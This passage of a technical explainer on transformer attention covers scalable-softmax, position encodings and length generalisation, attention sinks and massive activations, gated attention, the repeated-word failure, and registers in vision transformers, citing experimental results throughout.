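where the model learns $b>0$ and $p\ge1$, and $\mathrm{sgn}(x)$ is the sign of $x$. For positive logits this grows like a power of $x$, much more slowly than an exponential. Take $b=1$, $p=2$, one logit of 10 and ten logits of 1. SSA gives the largest $121/(121+40)=75\%$ of the weight, where softmax gives it 99.9%. If all the logits are then multiplied by a larger and larger factor, SSA approaches 91% and softmax approaches 100%.

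SSA disperses attention faster than softmax. It still divides positive terms by their sum, so bounded logits again produce weights that shrink like $1/n$. With the same $b$ and $p$, the token that led 3,999 others by 5.69 would get 1.1% of the weight instead of 7%, if its logit were 5.69 and the others' were 0. This does little harm when the task is to check every number, and Naim and colleagues found fewer errors with SSA, both with extreme values and with sequences of up to 200 numbers after training on at most 40. SSA would be a poor choice for finding one fact in a long document.

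They also trained two language models of 114 million parameters on ordinary web text, one with softmax and one with SSA. SSA reduced perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 21.86 to 19.73 on text similar to the training data and from 24.58 to 22.07 on Wikipedia. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, rose from 29% to 54%. But the softmax model looks suspiciously weak. It scored 25.5% on HellaSwag, about what guessing would give on a test with four options per question. The softmax model of Huang and colleagues, which was somewhat larger and trained on a similar amount of more carefully selected text, scored 41% on HellaSwag and 49% on ARC-Easy. The evidence for SSA is much better on the number tasks than on language until someone repeats the comparison with a stronger baseline.

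## Which position encodings work beyond the training length?

On a long input, even sharp attention can focus on the wrong token because the position information is unfamiliar. If the training texts had at most 1,000 tokens, a 3,000-token text has 2,000 position numbers that never occurred in training. Its tokens can also be up to 2,999 places apart, compared with at most 999 in training. These new positions and distances are out-of-distribution, and so is whatever the later layers compute from them.

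### How the encodings differ

The simplest encoding is a learned table with one vector per position. If the model was trained on sequences of up to 1,000 positions, row 1,001 either doesn't exist or still holds its random initial values. The sine and cosine waves of the 2017 transformer have values at every position, but at position 3,000 those values form a combination that the later layers were not trained on.

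Other encodings act inside attention and depend on the distance between two tokens. ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", subtracts a penalty from the logit in proportion to the distance. For a query at position $i$ and a key at an earlier position $j$, the logit is

$$e_{ij}=\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}-m\,(i-j).$$

Each head has its own fixed slope $m$. In a model with eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4 and so on down to 1/256.

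Rotary encoding, or RoPE, is the industry standard for large language models, according to Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*. It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point on a plane, and rotates the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Only the difference between the two rotations affects the dot product, so the logit is

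$$e_{ij}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_{r=0}^{d_k/2-1}|q_r|\,|k_r|\cos\!\big(\varphi_r+(i-j)\,\omega_r\big),\qquad \omega_r=10000^{-2r/d_k},$$

where $\varphi_r$ is the angle between the query's pair and the key's pair before rotation. The first pairs rotate quickly from one token to the next and the last ones very slowly.

A transformer can also leave out position encoding altogether, which researchers call NoPE. It still gets some information about order because the mask hides later tokens. If a head spreads its attention evenly, a recognisable start token gets a weight of $1/i$ at position $i$, and later layers can use that weight as a rough position number. The weights at positions 10 and 11 differ by 0.009, but those at 1,000 and 1,001 differ by only a millionth, so the position number is much rougher further on. Most image transformers have no such mask, so without position encoding they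 would have no information about order.

### One pair of tokens at two distances

Suppose a model was trained on texts of 1,000 tokens and uses 64-dimensional queries and keys. A query and key whose contents match well could be 500 tokens apart, which is within the training range, or 3,000 apart, which is outside it.

With ALiBi and a slope of 1/256, the penalty is 1.95 at a distance of 500 tokens and 11.7 at 3,000. Before normalisation, these penalties multiply a token's weight by 0.14 and 0.000008 respectively. The largest penalty in training was 3.9, so 11.7 is new, but it still follows the trained pattern of reducing weight with distance. However, the distant token gets almost no weight. A logit lead of 5.69, the average logit spread in Gemma 2B, offsets only about 1,460 tokens of distance in this head, and 11 tokens in the head with a slope of 1/2. But ALiBi also limits dispersion. If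 all tokens match equally well, the softmax denominator never exceeds about 257 times the nearest token's term, however long the text is.

With RoPE, a match between query and key that raises the logit within the training length can lower it at longer distances. The pair with $r=24$ rotates by $\omega_r=0.001$ radians per token. If the query and key point the same way in this pair, the angle at a distance of 500 is 0.5 radians and its cosine is 0.88. Within the training length the angle never exceeds 1 radian, so the cosine stays between 0.54 and 1 and a match always raises the logit. At a distance of 3,000 the angle is 3 radians and the cosine is −0.99, so the same match lowers the logit by almost as much as it would raise it at distance zero. The fastest pair avoids this problem because it turns full circle about every six tokens, so training covered all of its angles.

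YaRN, a method for rescaling RoPE, leaves the fast pairs alone and slows the slow ones in proportion to the increase in length. For a text three times as long as those in training, $\omega_r=0.001$ becomes 0.00033, so the angle at a distance of 3,000 is 1 radian, as it previously was at 1,000. The slow pairs then separate nearby tokens less clearly. Engineers usually also fine-tune the model on some longer texts.

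### New distances within a familiar length

Unfamiliar angles only partly explain RoPE's failures. In a longer text, the position numbers and the distances a task requires usually increase together. Nevermann and Gros separated them by keeping every input at 256 tokens and changing only how far back the model had to look. The model received ten random numbers and a marker, then other material, and had to repeat the ten numbers after a second marker. In training, the two markers were 15 to 25 tokens apart. A harder version required the model to repeat only the even numbers, in their original order.

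Transformers with ALiBi, RoPE and NoPE were all accurate at the trained distances. At other distances, NoPE did best and RoPE did worst. A 256-token input contains pairs of tokens at every distance up to 255, so RoPE's angles at the test distances had all occurred in training, but the answer had never been at those distances. One possible explanation, which the experiment does not test, is that RoPE makes it easy to learn a rule like "attend about 20 tokens back", which works only at the trained distances, while a model without position encoding has to find the marker.

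When Nevermann and Gros raised the longest trained distance in steps from 5 to 50, the models handled more untrained distances, but the gain was less than proportional. Training a model on both versions of the task together, with the harder one at distances of 45 to 55, made NoPE and ALiBi worse at plain copying, even at the distances used to train that version, but did not make RoPE worse. The tests supplied the correct preceding tokens at each step, so one mistake could not lead to another as it can when a model writes freely.

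### Training on random positions

Another way to avoid unfamiliar position numbers is to train on a wider range. One method numbers the tokens of a 1,000-token text with random integers in increasing order, drawn for example from 1 to 8,000. The model then trains on large position numbers and large distances without processing a long text. The method stops working past 8,000, and developers have to choose that limit in advance.

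Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, remove the limit by using fractions. For each training text of $n_{\mathrm{tr}}$ tokens, they draw that many random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them. At test time, an input of $n_{\mathrm{in}}$ tokens gets evenly spaced positions in the same range,

$$p_i=\frac{2i-1}{2\max(n_{\mathrm{tr}},n_{\mathrm{in}})}.$$

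One method gives each token a position between 0 and 1,000 and feeds it to an ordinary encoding such as RoPE. If the training texts have four tokens and a test text has eight, the test positions are 62.5, 187.5 and so on up to 937.5, so none is out of range. The gaps between tokens shrink, but training positions are sampled at random, which also produces many small gaps. In a long training text, roughly 39% of the gaps are less than half the average. The model still hasn't seen a text in which every gap is small, which may be why accuracy keeps falling as inputs get longer.

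With sine and cosine position encodings, random float sampling kept about 80% accuracy on a copying task at twice the training length. With RoPE, its accuracy averaged 83.7% on the untrained lengths. A model with no position encoding, the best method in an earlier comparison by Kazemnejad and colleagues, had about 20% accuracy at one and a half times the training length. Sampling random integers did worse than sampling floats because it needed more training steps. Squeezing the positions of a longer text into the old range also did worse, although Shimizu and colleagues left out the fine-tuning that normally goes with that method. Accuracy also depended heavily on the match between training and test positions. When they drew the training positions from a bell curve but spaced the test positions evenly, accuracy fell to zero. It recovered to 81.9% when they spaced the test positions to follow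 the same curve.

The results on ordinary language are much weaker. Shimizu and colleagues trained models of around 100 million parameters and tested them on seven question sets. They set the context window to each set's median question length, so about half of the questions were too long for it. Average accuracy on these longer questions was 35.8% with random float sampling and 34.5% without it. Almost 90% of that gain comes from two of the seven sets. One is WinoGrande, where accuracy rose from 46.2% to 50.2%, which is about what guessing would score because each question has two options. The windows were also short, from 13 to 439 tokens. The language results therefore add little to the copying results, which are good evidence that the method works as intended.

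### Nine encodings on the same tasks

The broadest comparison is *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026). Altabaa and colleagues trained small transformers on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested them on sizes up to 256. They compared nine encodings: NoPE, NoPE with a start token, sine and cosine waves, RoPE, YaRN, ALiBi and three older relative schemes. Among the older schemes, the T5 bias adds a learned number to the logit for each range of distances, Shaw's encoding learns a vector for each distance up to 16, and DeBERTa's compares content with relative position in both directions. They tested each encoding in models with 2, 4 and 8 layers, and trained each of the 27 configurations from five random starting points (seeds).

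One of the tasks, 1-hop induction, is a simple form of retrieval. Each symbol in the input string is one of four, as in "c d a b a c d". The model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the last symbol and give the symbol that followed it. Here the last symbol is "d", the earlier "d" is the second symbol, and the answer is "a". Language models use the same operation to continue a pattern from earlier in a text. In the 2-hop and 3-hop versions, the model repeats this step, starting each time from the symbol that the previous step gave.

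Altabaa and colleagues credited a run with reaching a given length only if it scored at least 90% at all five training sizes and at every tested size, in steps of 16, up to that length. They rescaled accuracy so that the best constant answer scores 0% and perfect accuracy scores 100%. For 1-hop induction on inputs of 32 symbols or more, where a constant answer is right about a quarter of the time, a score of 90% means about 92.5% actual accuracy. They judged whole tasks much more leniently, counting a task as solved if any one of the 135 runs reached length 256.

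| Task | Did any run reach size 256? |
|---|---|
| Are all the bits 1? Are most of them 1? | Yes |
| Is the number of 1s odd? | No |
| Give the symbol at a stated address among the first 20 | Yes, with sine and cosine waves |
| 1-hop induction | Yes, in 5 of 27 configurations, with relative encodings |
| 2-hop and 3-hop induction | No |
| Follow nested brackets of one type, to any depth | Yes, in one run, with NoPE and a start token |
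| Follow nested brackets, at most four deep | No |
| Add two binary numbers | No |
| Is this edge in the list? (trained on the final answer only) | No |
| The same, with training labels for every edge | Yes, in one configuration, with Shaw's encoding |

No encoding, including NoPE and the relative schemes, was best on every task. This may be because different tasks suit different encodings, though that is an interpretation made after seeing the results. An address among the first 20 symbols is an absolute position, which the waves encode. In 1-hop induction, the answer comes directly after the matching symbol, so relative distance matters. With one type of bracket, counting the open brackets is enough, and no position is needed.

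The "yes" entries show that training can find a solution that carries over to longer inputs, which matters for theory, but they don't show that an engineer who chooses the encoding will get one. For brackets of any depth, only one run out of 135 succeeded. Training that configuration again could easily fail, because one success in five attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%, and the configuration was picked as the best of 27. For 1-hop induction, five configurations had at least one successful seed, so between 5 and 25 of the 135 runs reached length 256. If a configuration succeeds with one seed in five on average, the best of five seeds will still succeed about two times in three.

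The results for small models may not transfer to large ones either. Altabaa and colleagues gave the same kinds of task to five pretrained language models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini, with step-by-step reasoning switched off. On longer inputs, the models failed at finding the majority and looking up an address, both of which the small transformers had learned. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5 solved most of the tasks up to size 128.

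### What theory promises about longer inputs

To study which tasks transformers can learn to do at any length, Xinting Huang, Michael Hahn and others proposed the limit transformer, an imaginary transformer that accepts inputs of unlimited length. They showed that if a limit transformer can do a task, an idealised learner that picks the simplest model consistent with its data will get the task right at every length once its training examples are long enough. This covers any task that can be programmed in C-RASP, a language for programs that count how many earlier tokens have some property. Finding the majority is one such task. C-RASP cannot express whether a count is odd, and *Rational Transductors* (Mohri, 2026) adds a separate recurrent component to the transformer for that kind of task.

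Altabaa and colleagues compared the predictions of seven theories with their own results on longer inputs. C-RASP did best, with 13 of 16 predictions correct. It wrongly predicted failure on 1-hop induction, because counting programs cannot look up a token by its content. It also wrongly predicted success on nested brackets of limited depth, for both one and two bracket types.

"Long enough" can be very long. Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, consider two limit transformers with one layer that give nearly the same output on every input up to length $N$. They prove that the two also nearly agree on all longer inputs if $N$ is of the order of the larger of two terms,

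$$2^{p/\gamma}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta^7\left(\frac{L\,\tau\,|\Sigma|^3}{\varepsilon}\right)^{2}.$$

Here $p$ is the number of bits of precision, $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between the highest logit and a lower one, $L$ measures the size of the weights, $|\Sigma|$ is the number of different tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is the tolerated error. The position vectors repeat every $\Delta$ tokens, and the model can use exact distance only up to $\tau$ tokens. For any long input, the proof constructs a short one in which the tokens that receive attention occur in nearly the same proportions, so both models must treat the two inputs almost alike. With 16 bits of precision, the first term is 256 for a gap of 2 and 65,536 for a gap of 1. Doubling the number of different tokens multiplies the second term by 64. These are upper bounds, and shorter examples may well be enough, but with a vocabulary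 of tens of thousands of tokens the bound is too large to be useful.

The theorem also assumes that the models agree on every possible input up to length $N$, and no training set contains them all. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, ask how many random examples are needed. For transformers with fixed precision and no position encoding, they derive a threshold length $C$ below which nothing is guaranteed. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and $C=20$. An input may need to contain a particular sequence of 20 tokens, possibly with others in between, to reveal everything the model has to learn. About one in a million random inputs of length 20 contains that sequence, compared with at least half of those of length 40. Doubling the length therefore cuts the required number of examples by a factor of at least 500,000. Experiments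 with trained transformers, tested at five times the training length, showed the same pattern in milder form. But Henry and colleagues kept only runs that fitted their training data perfectly, so these results provide little evidence about how often training succeeds.

There may be no useful formula for the required training length of more capable transformers. Henry and colleagues cite a 2026 proof by Yang and others that this length can grow faster than any program could calculate when models are not shallow.

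### Does the theory cover RoPE?

The guarantees for limit transformers depend on strict assumptions about position. Absolute position vectors must repeat exactly after a fixed number of tokens. Any other position term must be a number added to the attention logit, depend only on the distance between tokens, and be zero beyond some fixed distance. In the version behind the formula above, the logits also grow with the logarithm of the input length, as in Scalable-Softmax but not in an ordinary transformer.

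RoPE meets the condition that only distance matters, but not the others. It rotates the query and key, so the effect of a given distance depends on the content of both tokens instead of being a fixed number added to the logit. The effect does not vanish at any distance; for example, the cosine at 3,000 tokens is −0.99. It also never repeats exactly, because a pair that turns by 1 radian per token never returns to the same angle. The theorems therefore don't apply to RoPE, which most large language models use.

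NoPE meets all the conditions on position. The T5 bias does too, after a small adjustment. It gives all distances beyond 128 the same value, and subtracting that value from every logit makes the far terms zero without changing the softmax weights. ALiBi does not meet them, because its penalty keeps growing with distance. YaRN and random float sampling also fail, because they give the same two neighbouring tokens different position terms in short and long texts.

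Henry and colleagues get a little closer to real encodings by adding heads that attend only to the last $W$ tokens, a simplified stand-in for position information. The guarantee still holds but is much weaker. With two layers and a window of four tokens, one of their two thresholds grows ninefold and the other no longer applies. With two different tokens, the guaranteed chance of progress at each step also falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 512.

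## Does removing attention sinks make models more reliable?

Because softmax weights must sum to one, an attention head has no direct way to ignore every token. For example, a head that has learned to find the subject of a verb still has to put all its weight somewhere when the current token is a comma. In trained language models, most of that weight usually lands on the first token, which is often just a marker for the start of the text. An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention but carries little information. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang et al., 2025) found that in an ordinary model with 15 billion parameters, the first token received 46.7% of the attention on average across layers, and 83% in one layer.

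Attention sinks have a function, even though they look wasteful. A model that has learned to depend on a sink can break when it disappears or appears in the wrong place, so removing it may not be the easy improvement it seems.

### How a head uses a sink

Suppose a head compares the current token with a sink and 99 other tokens, and none of the 99 is relevant, so all have a logit of 0. Without the sink, the head would output the average of 99 unrelated value vectors, and the residual connection would add that noise to the current token's representation. If the sink has a logit of 8, it gets 97% of the weight, since $e^8\approx2{,}981$. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that sinks contribute little to the output, so the head outputs almost nothing. If one of the 99 tokens is relevant and has a logit of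 12, it gets 98% of the weight and the head works normally. In effect, the sink sets a threshold that a token's logit has to exceed before the token gets most of the weight.

*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, 2026) describes how Xiao and others kept only the most recent tokens in a model's memory so that it could process endless text efficiently. This deleted the sink, and prediction error rose by orders of magnitude as soon as the first few tokens dropped out. Keeping just four of those tokens in memory fixed the problem.

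Whether a sink forms depends partly on the training task. Rizwan and colleagues trained the same small transformer on two tasks, three times each. When the model had to predict the next token at every position, the first token received 31.6% of the attention on average. When it only had to answer a question at the end, the first token received 4.9%, and the model answered about equally well. The next-token runs ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%, but even the lowest was above all three question-only runs. This fits the idea that sinks form because a head has to produce an output even at positions where it has nothing useful to attend to.

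### How sinks and massive activations are related

In most language models, the sink token also has a few massive activations, which are internal values far larger than the others in the same layer. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how they arise in the Llama and Qwen model families.

The mask allows the first token to attend only to itself, so nothing else in the text affects its attention output. The early layers apply the same linear transformation to whatever token is there, and this turns its vector towards a particular direction $s$. A feed-forward layer then amplifies that direction. For a few of the numbers in the vector, the output is roughly

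$$\lambda\,(s\cdot h)^2,$$

where $h$ is the normalised input and $\lambda$ is very large. Doubling the alignment with $s$ quadruples the output. The residual connections carry the huge values through the middle layers, until a layer near the end adds values of similar size and opposite sign. In seven models, more than 98% of all vocabulary items acquired massive activations when Sun and colleagues put them first. Full stops and line breaks sometimes do so later in a text, because early heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

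Normalisation connects the huge values to the sink. For example, two tokens might have the vectors (1000, 1, −2, 1.5) and (1000, −3, 1, 2). Rescaling them to a root mean square of 1 gives about (2, 0.002, −0.004, 0.003) and (2, −0.006, 0.002, 0.004), which are practically identical. The next attention layer therefore receives nearly the same vector whatever the first token was, and computes nearly the same key. Many heads learn queries that match this key unless something else matches better.

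*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process and locates it in one layer per model. In Qwen3-4B, it is layer 7, where normalisation and the feed-forward network together amplify the first token. Sun and colleagues report that the process occurs in one or two places, depending on the model. They found two consecutive layers in Qwen2.5 7B, so it may not always occur in a single layer.

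In both accounts, massive activations usually help to create sinks, but Sun and colleagues also showed that each can occur without the other. They trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model, each on 100 billion tokens. In the table, the sink ratio measures how common sinks are, and the perplexity is for ordinary web text.

| Change to the model or its training | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
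|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalisation after each attention and feed-forward step | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| A function that limits each number separately, instead of normalisation | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Training only on predictions from position 1,024 onwards | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| A gate on the attention output (explained below) | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |

Extra normalisation removes most of the massive activations and leaves the sinks, while training only on late positions does the reverse. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks mainly help attention heads ignore distant words and predict from nearby ones, which matters less if every training prediction has a long context. Perplexity hardly changes in any of these experiments, so a model can predict ordinary text about as well with or without either phenomenon. The experiments did not test unusual text.

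### Why one repeated word can derail a model

When asked to repeat a single word many times, some language models start correctly and then drift into unrelated text. Yona and colleagues traced this failure to the attention sink mechanism, which the repeated word triggers by mistake.

Suppose the input has $k$ ordinary tokens followed by $n$ copies of one word. Rotary position encoding changes only queries and keys, so in the first layer every copy has the same value vector $v$. If the last copy gives the ordinary tokens a total weight of $w$, its attention output is

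$$(1-w)\,v+w\,\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the ordinary tokens' values. Dispersion makes $w$ shrink as the copies accumulate. For example, let there be 10 ordinary tokens whose logits are 3 higher than those of the copies. They have 80% of the weight among 50 copies, 17% among 1,000 and 5% among 4,000. The output therefore approaches $v$. If the word had been the first token, with nothing else to attend to, the output would have been exactly $v$.

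So a late copy increasingly resembles a token at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove that, as $n$ grows, the last copy's vector converges at every layer to the vector the same word has on its own. The proof covers any bounded position encoding that acts only on queries and keys.

In Llama 2, the early layers detect the first token by the fact that it can attend only to itself. Heads in the first layer tend to attend to tokens other than the current one, which only the first token cannot do. A few neurons in the next feed-forward layer respond to these heads' output and produce the massive activations. When copies of a token look like first tokens, the same neurons respond to them, and the middle layers give large amounts of attention to dozens or hundreds of false sinks.

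Yona and colleagues tested the explanation by setting the responsible neurons to zero. This shrank the unusually large vectors for both the real first token and the repeated words. They found such neurons in Llama 1, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. False sinks appeared after about 450 repetitions in Llama 1 and 4,000 in Llama 3. The explanation is incomplete because some words never produced false sinks in Llama 2, and the first layer's method of detecting the start was specific to that model. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

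The repair changes one neuron. For Llama 2, the program records the neuron's activation at the second token, where it is normally low, and uses that value at every later position. The real first token keeps its sink, and no other token can acquire one through this neuron. In the examples Yona and colleagues show, the repaired model continues repeating the word. They do not give a success rate over many words, so it is hard to tell how complete the repair is.

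Its effect on ordinary tasks was small. Llama 2's scores on five standard benchmarks changed by −0.2 to +1.0 points. Llama 1 lost 1.8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and changed little on the others. Mistral lost 0.5 to 1.1 points on all five, which may be a small but real decline, though Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible.

This is the clearest case of work on sinks directly addressing an unexpected input. The remedy preserves the real sink. It also leaves the underlying convergence in place, so the model still has trouble telling a very long run of one word from a single instance of it and cannot reliably count the repetitions.

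### Giving heads a way to contribute nothing

A gate makes the sink unnecessary. Gated attention multiplies the output of each head by numbers between 0 and 1 that depend on the current token:

$$Y'=Y\odot\sigma(XW_\theta),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

Here $Y$ is the attention output, $X$ contains the tokens' normalised vectors at the start of the layer, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. If an entry of $XW_\theta$ is −3, the gate lets through only 5% of the matching entry of $Y$, compared with 95% at +3. When no token is useful to a head, its gate can close, which suppresses the head's output whatever its attention weights are.

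Qiu and colleagues, most of them on Alibaba's Qwen team, compared more than 30 variants, which differed in where the gate was, whether each head had its own, and how far it could close. They trained mixture-of-experts models, which have 15 billion parameters but use about 2.5 billion for each token, and dense models with 1.7 billion parameters. The longest training runs used 3.5 trillion tokens.

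| Gate | Attention on first token | Average largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 1,053 | 6.026 |
| On the attention output, separate for each head | 4.8% | 94 | 5.761 |
| The same, but shared by all heads | 30.1% | 286 | 5.801 |
| On the value vectors, before attention averages them | 29.7% | 125 | 5.820 |
| On the attention output, but the same for every input | 36.4% | 471 | 5.917 |
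| On the attention output, but never below 0.5 | 45.1% | 892 | 5.900 |

The perplexities match those of the 15-billion-parameter models after 400 billion tokens of training. Qiu and colleagues report that their gated models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens had no sinks either.

The successful gate is nearly closed most of the time, with an average value of 0.116. The sink remains if the gate cannot close or cannot respond to the current token. A gate on the value vectors depends on the token being attended to, not the current token, so it can't turn a head off for a comma and on for the next verb. It removes most of the massive activations but leaves much of the sink, which is another case of a change affecting one much more than the other.

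Sun and colleagues independently reproduced the main result in their 7-billion-parameter model, where the sink ratio fell from 46.0% to 4.5%. They interpret the sink as a substitute for a gate that disappears once the model has a real one. They also mention a remedy within softmax, which is to add 1 to the denominator. This is equivalent to adding an imaginary token with a logit of 0 and a value vector of zeros, so the weights on the real tokens can sum to less than one.

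The gate's influence on training may explain why it also affects massive activations. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (Kim, Shin and Park, 2026) points out that when many tokens attend to the same sink, their attention outputs share a common pattern. The gate weakens this pattern by scaling each token's output separately. During training, every token that attends to the sink also sends an error signal back to the sink's value vector. These signals add up, and earlier work connects that build-up with massive activations. Each signal passes through the gate on its way back, so a nearly closed gate reduces it.

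Most of the gate's benefits are in ordinary performance. It lowered perplexity and raised the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.8% to 60.8%. The extra parameters do not explain these gains, because using the same number of parameters for more attention heads lowered perplexity only to 5.953 and did not improve MMLU. The gate also made training steadier. At a high learning rate, a 48-layer model failed to train without the gate but trained normally with it. This is a kind of reliability, but it matters to the people training the model and is little evidence of how the finished model handles strange inputs.

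### What gates do for longer texts

The main evidence about unexpected inputs comes from texts longer than those in training. Qiu and colleagues took models trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, mostly in texts of 4,096 tokens, and trained them further on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then used YaRN to rescale the position encoding for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, without more training. They tested the models on RULER, a set of synthetic long-text tasks such as finding hidden facts.

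| Model | 4k | 8k | 16k | 32k | 64k | 128k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate, before YaRN | 88.89 | 85.88 | 83.15 | 79.50 | – | – |
| Gate, before YaRN | 90.56 | 87.11 | 84.61 | 79.77 | – | – |
| No gate, after YaRN | 82.90 | 71.52 | 61.23 | 37.94 | 37.51 | 31.65 |
| Gate, after YaRN | 88.13 | 80.01 | 76.74 | 72.88 | 66.60 | 58.82 |

On inputs within the trained length, the gate makes almost no difference, which suggests that sinks do little harm there. At 128,000 tokens, the gated model scores 27 points higher than the ungated one.

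YaRN changed the models' position encoding as well as extending their length. At 32,000 tokens, a length the ungated model had handled well before this change, its score fell from 79.50 to 37.94. Much of the gated model's advantage therefore seems to come from tolerating the new encoding. Qiu and colleagues suggest a possible but unproven explanation: a sink relies on a precise match between queries and the first token's key, which the rescaling disturbs, whereas a gate does not depend on position. The gap might also be smaller in practice, since engineers usually fine-tune a model after rescaling.

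It is unclear whether a gate would prevent the repeated-word failure. In the first layer, each copy of the word has the same vector and therefore the same gate, so the gated output still converges to the output for the word on its own. But a gated model might avoid the failure anyway, because it has no strong sink mechanism for the copies to trigger. This would need to be tested, and the test would be easy to run.

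Shi and colleagues argue that sinks are useful in moderation and shouldn't be removed completely. They weakened the sink in already trained models by setting some of the numbers in the first token's vector to zero before attention. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, this raised MMLU from 53.8% to 54.3% and the score on a set of difficult science questions from 86.7% to 87.5%. These improvements are small and, again, on ordinary benchmarks. The finding doesn't really contradict the results for gates, because a model needs some of its sink unless it was trained with a gate and learned to work without one.

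### Registers in image transformers

Image transformers have a similar problem, but they have no meaningless first token to use as a sink. Instead, a few patches in plain areas, such as a clear sky, acquire very long vectors and attract much of the attention. The model appears to discard what these patches show and use them to store information about the whole picture. Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, trained a simple classifier on single tokens from DINOv2, an image model. The classifier identified the object in 84.5% of pictures when given the token from one of these outlier patches, compared with 73.3% when given the token from a central patch.

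Darcet and others proposed register tokens as a solution in 2024. Registers are extra tokens that contain no part of the image. A model trained with them stores its global information there instead of in the image patches, but existing models have to be retrained from scratch to use them.

Jiang and colleagues found a way to add a register to a model that has already been trained. In one version of OpenCLIP, a model that matches images with text, fewer than ten neurons in a single layer produced the outliers. For each of these register neurons, their method moves the highest activation anywhere in the picture to an added token, which starts as a vector of zeros, and sets the neuron to zero everywhere else. The long outlier vector then forms in the added token. Switching off the neurons without adding a token reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so this model also needs somewhere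 to keep what it stored in the outliers.

The added register makes the attention maps much cleaner but barely changes accuracy at image classification. DINOv2's accuracy on ImageNet stayed at 86.3%, while a version trained with registers scored 86.7%. Its score for dividing pictures into labelled regions rose from 48.2 to 49.1, the same as with trained registers. The largest gain was about 20 points, in locating objects without labels, a task that uses the internal maps directly.

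Only one of the reported benefits concerns hostile inputs. In a typographic attack, someone puts a misleading word into a picture, such as "dog" on a photograph of a cat. Jiang and colleagues moved the outliers onto the area with the writing, which erased the model's local information about it, and report a 43% improvement in robustness. The method requires locating the writing first, so the result does not show that a model with an ordinary register resists such attacks.

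*Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) tested the original claims on more models. It confirmed that outliers in the largest DINOv2 model tend to occur in uniform areas. Darcet and others had linked outliers to models with more than 300 million parameters, but the paper also found them in small versions of OpenCLIP and DeiT3, another image model. It found none in the original DINO or in one mid-sized DINOv2. Some patches received a great deal of attention without having unusually long vectors. As in language models, strong attention and large internal values often occur together but are separate. An engineer should measure both before adding registers, because a model may have only one of the problems, or neither.

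### Do the results hold in small and very large models?

Rizwan and colleagues tried to reproduce the gating effect in September 2026 with models of about one million parameters. The gate reduced the share of attention on the first token from 31.6% to 26.1%, a drop far smaller than the differences between training runs of the same model, and they call the result inconclusive. They say the likely reason is that their gate had not learned to close. After 1,500 training steps, its average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in the Qwen team's model. The experiment is therefore weak evidence against gates in large models, especially since Sun and colleagues found the effect at 7 billion parameters. It does show that adding a gate is not enough, because the model also has to learn to use it during training.

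The pilot's other main claim is that sinks, massive activations and position bias change independently. Position bias means that a model finds a fact more easily in some parts of a text than in others. The evidence that sinks and massive activations change independently is fairly good. The gate halved the largest activations, while the sink changed no more than it varies between runs, and the larger studies also suggest this independence.

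The pilot's figures on position bias conflict. In one measurement, on texts eight times the training length, the gated model found 22% of facts in the first tenth of the text and 50% in the last, a steeper rise than without the gate. In another, which divided the texts into quarters, the gated model found 35.7% in the first quarter and 35.9% in the last, while the ungated model found 20.6% and 35.8%. Both models also scored close to the 25% expected from picking one of the four candidate answers in the text at random. The pilot therefore does not establish that removing a sink leaves a model reading its input unevenly, though this remains plausible.

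Developers have adopted gates despite these gaps. According to Kim and colleagues, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next uses the gate that the Qwen team tested. Rizwan and colleagues describe a more radical design in Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that accepts a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 24 use gated attention over the whole text. The other 69 use a form of linear attention, which summarises earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory and has no softmax weights to concentrate on a sink. Kimi K3 also has no position encoding, so its developers do not need to rescale one for longer texts.

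Rizwan and colleagues write that the developers' report on Kimi K3 gives benchmark scores at a million tokens but no measurements of sinks or massive activations. With so many changes in one model, good scores cannot show what the gates contributed. They have published a plan for measuring the sink, with criteria fixed in advance. They will count it as removed if the first token gets less than 5% of the attention at every length tested, and as still present if the token gets more than 20% at any length. The measurement can cover only the 24 layers that have softmax weights, so they intend to report each layer separately.

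## Can sensitivity to small input changes be bounded?

Tests of gates and sinks cover only particular inputs, whereas a Lipschitz bound holds for all of them. In symbols, a network $f$ with the bound $K$ satisfies

$$\|f(x)-f(y)\|\le K\,\|x-y\|$$

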